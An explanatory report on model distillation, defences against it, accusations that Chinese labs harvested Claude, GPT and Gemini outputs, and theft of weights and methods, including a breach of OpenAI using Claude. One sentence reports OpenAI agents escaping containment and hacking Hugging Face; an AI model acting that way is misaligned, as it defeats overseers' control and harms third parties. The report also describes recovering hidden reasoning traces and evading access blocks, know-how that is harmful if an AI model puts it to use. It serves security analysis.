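Reasoning models have since made copying easier. Libon and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2025 work as evidence that small models can learn to do well at mathematics and coding from a strong reasoning model, at a fraction of the usual training cost. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) tried this with commercial models, training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.8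 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, depending on which model supplied the solutions. Training on questions and answers without the steps raised it to only 3.4 percent.

Those gains are probably smaller than they look. The untrained model scored 0.8 percent on school arithmetic, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form, and a few thousand examples from almost any competent source would help with that. On the harder MATH problems, training on bare answers raised the student's score from 1 percent to 11 percent, and training on the commercial traces raised it only to between 12 and 16 percent.

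In more recent methods, the student attempts a task itself and learns from the teacher's guidance on those attempts. *ActionOPD* (2026) applies this to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, and teaches the student which actions to choose rather than which tokens to write. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks they were not trained on, and the stronger of two teachers produced the better students. The teacher and student can come from different developers.

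*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers long tasks where a student model can consult a teacher model but sees only its answers. The full method scored 59.8 on the main benchmark, against 52.1 for a student that learned only from its own successes, so access to the teacher added almost 8 points. Imitating the teacher's responses alone gave 55.4. On tasks outside its training, the 9-billion-parameter student solved 30.3 percent, almost the same as a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation (30.6 percent).

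Distillation seems to be better at bringing out abilities a student partly has than at giving it new ones. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students became more reliable, but mostly on problems they could already solve some of the time. At most an eighth of a student's improvement came from problems it had never solved before training. These were small models, so the result may differ for large ones, but it fits the 2023 finding that the base model matters most.

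If that is right, distillation is most useful to a developer who already has a good model. Such a developer also depends less on the details that providers withhold. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that matching a slightly larger teacher's probabilities added 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 1.7 billion. Larger students could more often continue from the middle of a teacher's solution without help.

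### Hiding the reasoning

The most common defence is to withhold the reasoning trace or show only a summary, but this also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that readable traces help people trust the output. They also note that distilled models often lose the safety training of the models they were copied from, so a provider may have safety as well as competitive reasons to make copying harder.

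Zhang and colleagues tested how well hiding a model's reasoning works against a copier who tries to reconstruct it. They trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, then trained student models on the result. The Qwen student scored 43.7 percent on JEEBench, compared with 27.6 percent when trained on the answers alone. Ten thousand queries cost $173.

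However, the same student also scored 43.7 percent when it trained on R1's traces without GPT-5.4 mini. A Llama student did better with R1's traces than with the reconstructed ones. GPT-5.4 mini clearly helped only when the copier had a weak open model to work with, raising the Qwen student's score from 19.7 to 31.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues expect a larger benefit when a closed model is far ahead of every open one. Frontier providers worry most about that case, but this experiment didn't test it because R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good.

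The evidence on summaries is mixed. Allouah and colleagues' student model learned a fair amount from them, but Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student fell to 1.6 percent on JEEBench after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. One possible reason is that Qwen already had reasoning skills that the training could damage, while Allouah and colleagues started with a model that could barely answer.

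For hiding the reasoning trace to work, the provider must also keep customers from recovering it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that ordinary API customers could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and they disclosed the problem.

### Spoiling the answers

A provider can also alter the visible text so that people can use it but students learn little from it. Allouah and colleagues describe the general form of this defence as

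$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible response, and each π is the probability that the model gives that response, before or after the change. *v* measures how much a student model would learn from the response, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If two responses are equally likely before the change but one has a *v* higher by 1, then at λ = 1 that response becomes about 2.7 times less likely than the other. The provider doesn't know what model the copier will train, so it estimates *v* with a small stand-in model.

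Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, estimates the value of each possible token from its effect on the stand-in's training. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper version called Product of Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the stand-in and so pulls the teacher towards what a weaker model would have written. They tested both against an ordinary student, which treats all responses equally, and an adaptive one, which gives more weight to the responses that help it most. The adaptive student sends no extra queries. These are the results on GSM8K:

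| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling looks worthwhile against an ordinary student model. When the student adapts, the defense lowers the copy's accuracy by 5 points, but it also makes the provider's own model 5 points less accurate and almost three times as slow for every customer. Some altered traces are also plainly broken. One of Allouah and colleagues' examples starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" many times. Hartman and colleagues try to avoid such visible damage by accounting for which sentences matter most to the reasoning.

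Libon and colleagues found antidistillation sampling even weaker. At the milder settings they tested, a copier who cleaned up the collected text and made two queries per question recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. A provider cannot easily forbid retries, because honest customers also need them when the defence spoils an answer. The researchers conclude that a claim about such a defence means little without details of how many queries and questions the copier has and which API features are available.

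Ma and colleagues reported much better results from a simpler approach, in which a second language model rewrites each trace before the customer sees it. Student accuracy fell below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, and the teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The effect persisted when a copier paraphrased the traces.

Allouah and colleagues then looked at the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. A two-word trace leaves almost nothing for a student model to learn from or a customer to read. On this dataset, the method seems to have worked mostly by removing the reasoning, which a provider can do without paying for a second model.

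### Marking the answers

A watermark is meant to help a provider prove that its model was copied. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target in 10 percent of the teacher's traces, then asked the suspected copies about the trigger. With 20 questions, they detected the mark at least 99 percent of the time in all three students. They falsely flagged models that had not trained on marked text at most 2 percent of the time. An older method that replaces words with synonyms also detected nearly every copy, but with the same number of questions it falsely flagged almost every other model too.

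Watermarking appears to do little harm to honest users, since the marked teacher was slightly more accurate than the original on GSM8K. But Ma and colleagues measured false alarms on clean versions of only three models, which is weak evidence for accusing a competitor. They also assumed that the copier learns from a single teacher. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether watermarks survive when a copier trains on reconstructed reasoning instead of the original text. Even a reliable watermark helps only if the provider can find and query the copy, which may be impossible if the copier uses it only internally.

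## Who copies frontier models, and what do they gain?

Most of the public evidence about who copies frontier models comes from the American companies that own them, and most of it concerns Chinese developers. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers who run large pools of fraudulent accounts.

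DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 percent of the total. Some of its prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, producing traces like those that providers hide. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach a model to avoid censored subjects. The accounts' activity was coordinated, and they shared payment methods. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

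Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts of different types. It wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, data analysis, computer vision, and using tools and computers as an agent. Later it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest of the three, with over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer seeking the best available model to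 copy would do this, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

A bigger case followed in June. In a letter that Reuters saw and Euronext carried, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If the operators spread the work evenly, each account sent about 26 requests a day, fewer than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

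Outsiders cannot check these counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, labels them allegations by the provider. It is also hard to know how many of the exchanges became training data. Anthropic reports that one reseller network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and US agencies say MiniMax's engineers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for everyday software work. Nobody in China can buy Claude legitimately, so engineers there need false accounts even for ordinary coding help.

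### Tokens and dollars

Anthropic counted exchanges, which could range from a one-line question to a long coding session. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). The table applies his range to each company and assumes an average price of $10 per million tokens, slightly more than Anthropic now charges for input to Fable 5.2 and a quarter of what it charges for output.

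| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $15,000–$38,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $340,000–$850,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $1.3–3.3 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $2.9–7.2 million |

If every token had cost the output price, the bills would have been four times as high. They were more likely lower than the table shows, because the companies could share flat-rate subscriptions or buy from discount resellers. Even the largest bill in the table is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

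The amounts of data for MiniMax and Moonshot are large. Lambert compares them with the 20 billion tokens his institute used for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the refinement that follows its initial training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, perhaps the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about.

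DeepSeek's share may matter a little more than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models, close to the top of DeepSeek's range. Zhang and colleagues changed a small student model's scores considerably with only 10,000 questions. But a company that already had R1 would learn less from another reasoning model than those student models did, and the grades Claude gave would hardly amount to a dataset.

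*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, goes too far in the other direction. It takes the total for Anthropic's first three cases, 150 to 400 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of this exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples behind R1 by orders of magnitude. A third of the total is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also took unequal shares, and DeepSeek's was less than 6.4 billion tokens.

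### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign the same month, with over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. In one instruction, the sender told Gemini to think in the user's language. The questions covered many kinds of task, so Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Under Lambert's assumption, the campaign amounts to 1 to 2.5 billion tokens.

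Google did not name a culprit or a country, but it attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers worldwide. It says that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. This is useful evidence about motive, because Google's threat analysts follow those groups closely and would have had strong reason to report such an attack.

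In a February 12 memo to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its regional block by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. According to passages of the memo that The News quotes, DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI had first accused DeepSeek a year earlier, shortly after DeepSeek released R1.

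Three companies reported similar behaviour within two weeks, and Anthropic adds that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The companies share an interest in making the accusation, but Google did not give the culprit's nationality, which would be strange if the aim were only to blame China.

### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for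 developing AI, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence is indirect, because even a large, sophisticated campaign may account for only part of a company's progress.

The agencies recommend detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing information between model providers, cloud companies and the services that relay requests to them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the warning signs, including round-the-clock use without human pauses and new subscriptions that hit their limits almost at once. Providers could shorten the reasoning they show to suspects, vary its style, or move suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

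Giving suspected copiers worse answers could harm honest customers. A company that runs automated jobs all night uses the service without pauses, as a copier does, and if the provider mistakes it for one, the company will pay for a good model and get a worse one without knowing why. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses, but this doesn't help such a company. A serious copier may well notice the change. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

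The advisory's lists of copied models contain timing errors. It says that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Models on DeepSeek's list | Released | What they could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to May 2025 | The updated R1 of mid-2025, or later versions of V3 |
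| Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | July and August 2025 | Later versions of V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | The last versions of V3 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025. So only two of the twelve models were clearly available in time for the releases that made DeepSeek famous. Read charitably, "R1 and V3" could cover every later version sold under those names. That would explain most of the list, but GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 still appeared after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied them.

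Other entries are odd too. The advisory says MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The advisory's list of 18 models for Moonshot counts one twice, since Nano Banana is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

The agencies probably recorded which American models each company queried, and someone later matched those records to the company's best-known products. If so, the lists are still fair evidence that the companies used the models, but poor evidence of what those models contributed to the original R1.

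The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek acquired by distillation. At $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 56 billion tokens to raise that figure by even 10%. The objection makes more sense if the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

### Is it theft?

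China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to a report in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating. They said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to a November Reuters story that NDTV ran as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

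For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that much of the copying is done openly. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a November 2024 paper how they used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Some developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

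Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers may be breaking a contract. Using false credentials to get access could be more serious. CNAS thinks it may amount to wire fraud and violate the main US law against computer hacking. Export law offers less help, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers sent through an API as a controlled item. A bill before Congress would authorise sanctions on companies that extract models without permission. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said in July that sanctions would be "on the table", according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

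American developers also distil competitors' models. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another, and when the lawyer asked if that was a yes, he said "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which quotes the exchange, says that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Providers have rarely enforced their terms against these groups.

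American companies also copy Chinese models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese ones, according to Lambert, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The commerce ministry's accusation that Americans distil Chinese models therefore has some basis. However, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights for others to use, so learning from their models doesn't require thousands of false accounts. Lambert would therefore call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking or abuse, and keep the word "distillation" for the technique. That distinction is sensible for a threat model, though Lambert has a stake in it because his institute distils other companies' models for its own research. The xAI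 case is harder to excuse this way, because OpenAI's main models are closed.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It says that rapid Chinese progress makes the controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress came from American models. This argument is difficult to test on its own, since slow Chinese progress would also count in favour of the controls. Anthropic also had investors to consider, as it was planning to sell shares. Ahead of that sale, Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune connected the Alibaba dispute with whether a frontier company can defend its lead.

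The American companies also face lawsuits over how they obtained their own training material. War on the Rocks notes that Anthropic paid the largest copyright settlement in history, and objects that no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic anything. These interests are reasons for caution about the accusations, especially the claims about how much distillation matters. They do little to undermine the claim that distillation happened, which Musk's answer and the published Chinese papers make more plausible.

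### How much of the gap does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Computing power gives a rough measure of how much distillation helps. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, and guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further. If the true multiple is four, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had four tenths, and a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half. Both sides of the argument could accept this result, since distillation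 would account for most of the catching up and the company would still be behind.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that the performance gain from distillation is shrinking. Distillation helps most at the start of post-training, when a model learns to imitate good solutions, especially in fields where the developer is weak. The model then has to practise on its own attempts, and this later stage now accounts for more of its final performance. The strongest teacher model is often not the easiest to learn from. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Moonshot's Kimi K3, whereas the advisory says Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train it. Moonshot could have collected the data and still gained little from it.

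The history of the gap is some evidence against the view that distillation is the main reason the gap is small. On SCSP's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The gap was smallest before most of the documented campaigns, and it widened during a year in which, according to the advisory, more Chinese companies took up distillation. But it might have widened further without distillation, and answers collected in late 2025 would mostly affect the models of 2026.

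CNAS argues that the companies are competent and face fierce competition, so they would not invest in distillation unless it benefited them. They probably do gain something, but if MiniMax's data cost a few million dollars at most, even a modest improvement would have justified buying it.

Companies that copy frontier models may gain a substitute for training data they cannot buy. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited several of the accused companies, writes on his blog Interconnected that China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce training material. He expected independent laboratories to depend on distillation more than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported fits badly with this expectation, since Anthropic attributes it to Alibaba, one of China's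 biggest technology companies. Xu thinks cutting off distillation would set some laboratories back only temporarily, because a data industry is not especially hard to build.

The cleanest test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. But CNAS notes that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It recommends smaller controlled experiments and closer study of what Chinese engineers say and which resellers they use.

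MiniMax's campaign offers another possible test of distillation's effect, because Anthropic saw which skills the company was asking about before the new model came out. If the model improved much more on those skills than on others, distillation would be a likely cause. But MiniMax sent 13 million requests about coding, so it was presumably also working hard on coding in other ways, which could explain the improvement too. CNAS sees the same problem in benchmark results. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, which may be because coding skills are easier to copy or because Chinese developers care more about them.

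If American providers blocked the copiers for a year and Chinese progress slowed sharply, the official who spoke to Reuters would have a much stronger case. But it would be hard to tell whether the block had worked, because foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

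## Who tries to break in for weights and trade secrets?

Stealing a model like Claude requires copying its weights out of the provider's systems, either by breaking in or by using an insider. Collecting the model's answers does not yield the weights, even at the scale of the 28.8 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The provider's systems also hold its training methods, and the best-documented thefts involve those methods rather than the weights.

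### What a thief gets from the weights

Distillation produces a new model with some of the original's skills. A thief who steals the weights gets the original model, including abilities that a copier would never have thought to ask about, and avoids the cost of training. RAND's (2024) study of securing weights concluded that the thief would otherwise need only computing power to run the model and its architecture (the way its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

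Stolen weights come without most of the safeguards, because the filters, identity checks and abuse logs run on the provider's systems. The weights include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds them can train the model further until it stops refusing.

Someone who steals a model's weights still has to pay for the computing to run it. RAND estimated that computing for a leading model in 2024 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that would leave the software firm with a $4,000 bill would cost a thief up to $500, and a newer model could well cost more. Someone who just wants cheap answers would do better with a stolen key, which requires no chips. Weights are more attractive to an attacker who wants to use the model where the provider can't watch, such as an intelligence agency that doesn't want an American company to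 see its questions.

Stolen weights also go out of date. MiniMax could move its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the release, but a thief with last year's weights would have to break in again to get the new one.

Model weights are large files, which makes them slower to steal. In 2024, frontier models already took up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about six months if the hardware limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. That limit still lets a server send out roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective with little burden on honest users, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

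### What the methods are worth

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, including model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and tricks for running a finished model faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are 16 months behind would need four times as much computing power for the same result. Distillation might bring a gain of about the same size, based on the rough guess in the previous section.

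Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of their own models much more useful.

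A stolen method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it. Its value also disappears once other researchers find or publish the same idea, which may take weeks or years. A method can also be small enough to leak in conversation, which limits on outgoing traffic would not stop. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

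### RAND's five tiers of attacker

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to get at weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public. The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

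- Running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about (4 methods)
- Stealing or guessing credentials (4)
- Breaking the system that controls access (4)
- Getting around that system, perhaps by finding a less secure copy of the weights (3)
- Attacks specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation (5)
- Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
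- Physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover (7)
- Attacks through suppliers (3)
- Human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion, or placing a spy as a job candidate (5)

Only five of the 38 methods are specific to AI. Many of the others are readily available to attackers. For example, a $180 USB cable can give them full remote control of a device.

RAND defined five tiers of attacker by the resources they can put into a single operation, and a security level to match each tier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same tiers.

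| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Some defences at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Standard security products, multifactor login |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
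| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, four layers |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Weights on an isolated network, eight layers |

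These tiers group attackers by their means, not their motives. The third contains terrorists, industrial spies and employees with a grudge, who want different things, because RAND judged that stopping them costs about the same. This grouping helps a provider set a security budget but does little to predict which of them will attack. A provider that stops at the second level has no planned defence against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

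RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 tier-four operations a year, but only a handful at tier five. Whether a state uses one of that handful on a frontier lab depends on how highly it ranks the lab against other targets, such as foreign armies and governments. The experts disagreed most about these state attackers. Some thought level-three defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a tier-five operation.

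### Can anyone reach the highest level?

In 2024, RAND wrote that level five was not yet possible because off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built data centres for running trained models at level five, with strictly separated parts, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build one today, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

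Such a data centre would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. That might suit a defence ministry, but ChatGPT would be hard to run that way because it is updated constantly and its tools access customers' mailboxes. The data centre would also protect only the weights inside it. RAND's earlier study says developers need to protect their models in other places too, including training and research, and a less secure copy in any of those would give a thief an easier route.

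Methods are even harder to protect, because they are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal them, six of which had no counterpart in the study of weights. One of these is elicitation, drawing a secret out of someone in conversation. The experts worried most about human intelligence and careless talk. They also judged that even tier-one amateurs could exploit leaked credentials, badly configured systems and former employees.

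Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, dividing up secrets so that few people and few accounts can reach all of them. At the two highest levels, this involves isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company might reasonably decide that these measures would slow its research more than a theft would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for that choice and suggest that a developer could protect its weights at level four and its methods at level two.

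### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, got from OpenAI's public web forum to its private code in under three days. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India.

The Wall Street Journal, in an account carried by Mint, reports that on July 23 the researchers found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside service that hosts the forum, processed certain images. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners to write code to exploit the flaw, but this didn't work well at first. That evening Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced a working attack in about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*.

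The attack got them into the forum's server, where they found users' login tokens, the strings that keep people signed in. The tokens should have worked only on the forum, but they also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts could reach the company's code on GitHub, a service for storing software.

The researchers could use an employee's ChatGPT account to read files in a repository called Monorepo. To prove they had access, they proposed a change to a documentation file that would have added their firm's name and links to two of their X accounts. Then they stopped and reported what they had found. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that Monorepo holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not the weights.

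OpenAI said that two problems, one in Discourse and one of its own, had been fixed. It limited what the forum's login tokens could access and cancelled the affected ones. Its review found only "limited reads" of information about the repository and of code changes. CNA reports that OpenAI closed the hole within about 14 hours of hearing about it and paid the researchers $6,500.

*Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), from the Azerbaijani technology site InfoCity, reports that the researchers put in a few hours of their own work and spent less than $3,000 on Claude. That budget fits RAND's second tier, which covers lone professionals. The researchers were skilled, and their version of Claude was not open to everyone, so an ordinary hacker might not have managed the break-in. But RAND defined its tiers by people, time and money, and one person with a good model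 can now do work that used to need several. CNA reports that security experts are increasingly concerned that AI makes sophisticated attacks fast and cheap, when they once took specialised teams months. If they are right, a defence designed to hold off one professional for several weeks gives less protection than it did in 2024.

Criminals may be able to get similar tools without Anthropic's approval. The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that people sell illicit access to accounts like Hacktron's on online forums for as little as $800.

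The researchers' motives were harmless. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they worked under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. InfoCity adds that the forum was formally outside the programme, so the reward covered only the login flaw. The links they tried to leave in OpenAI's documentation suggest that they also wanted publicity. Their success is good evidence that a thief could have reached OpenAI's methods, but not of how many thieves were trying.

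This was also unlikely to be the only way in. Earlier that month, a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the two incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers from their projects to defence. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

### The Google engineer

An insider can take trade secrets without exploiting a security flaw. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models.

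Several months after Ding began copying, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China an intern used his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office.

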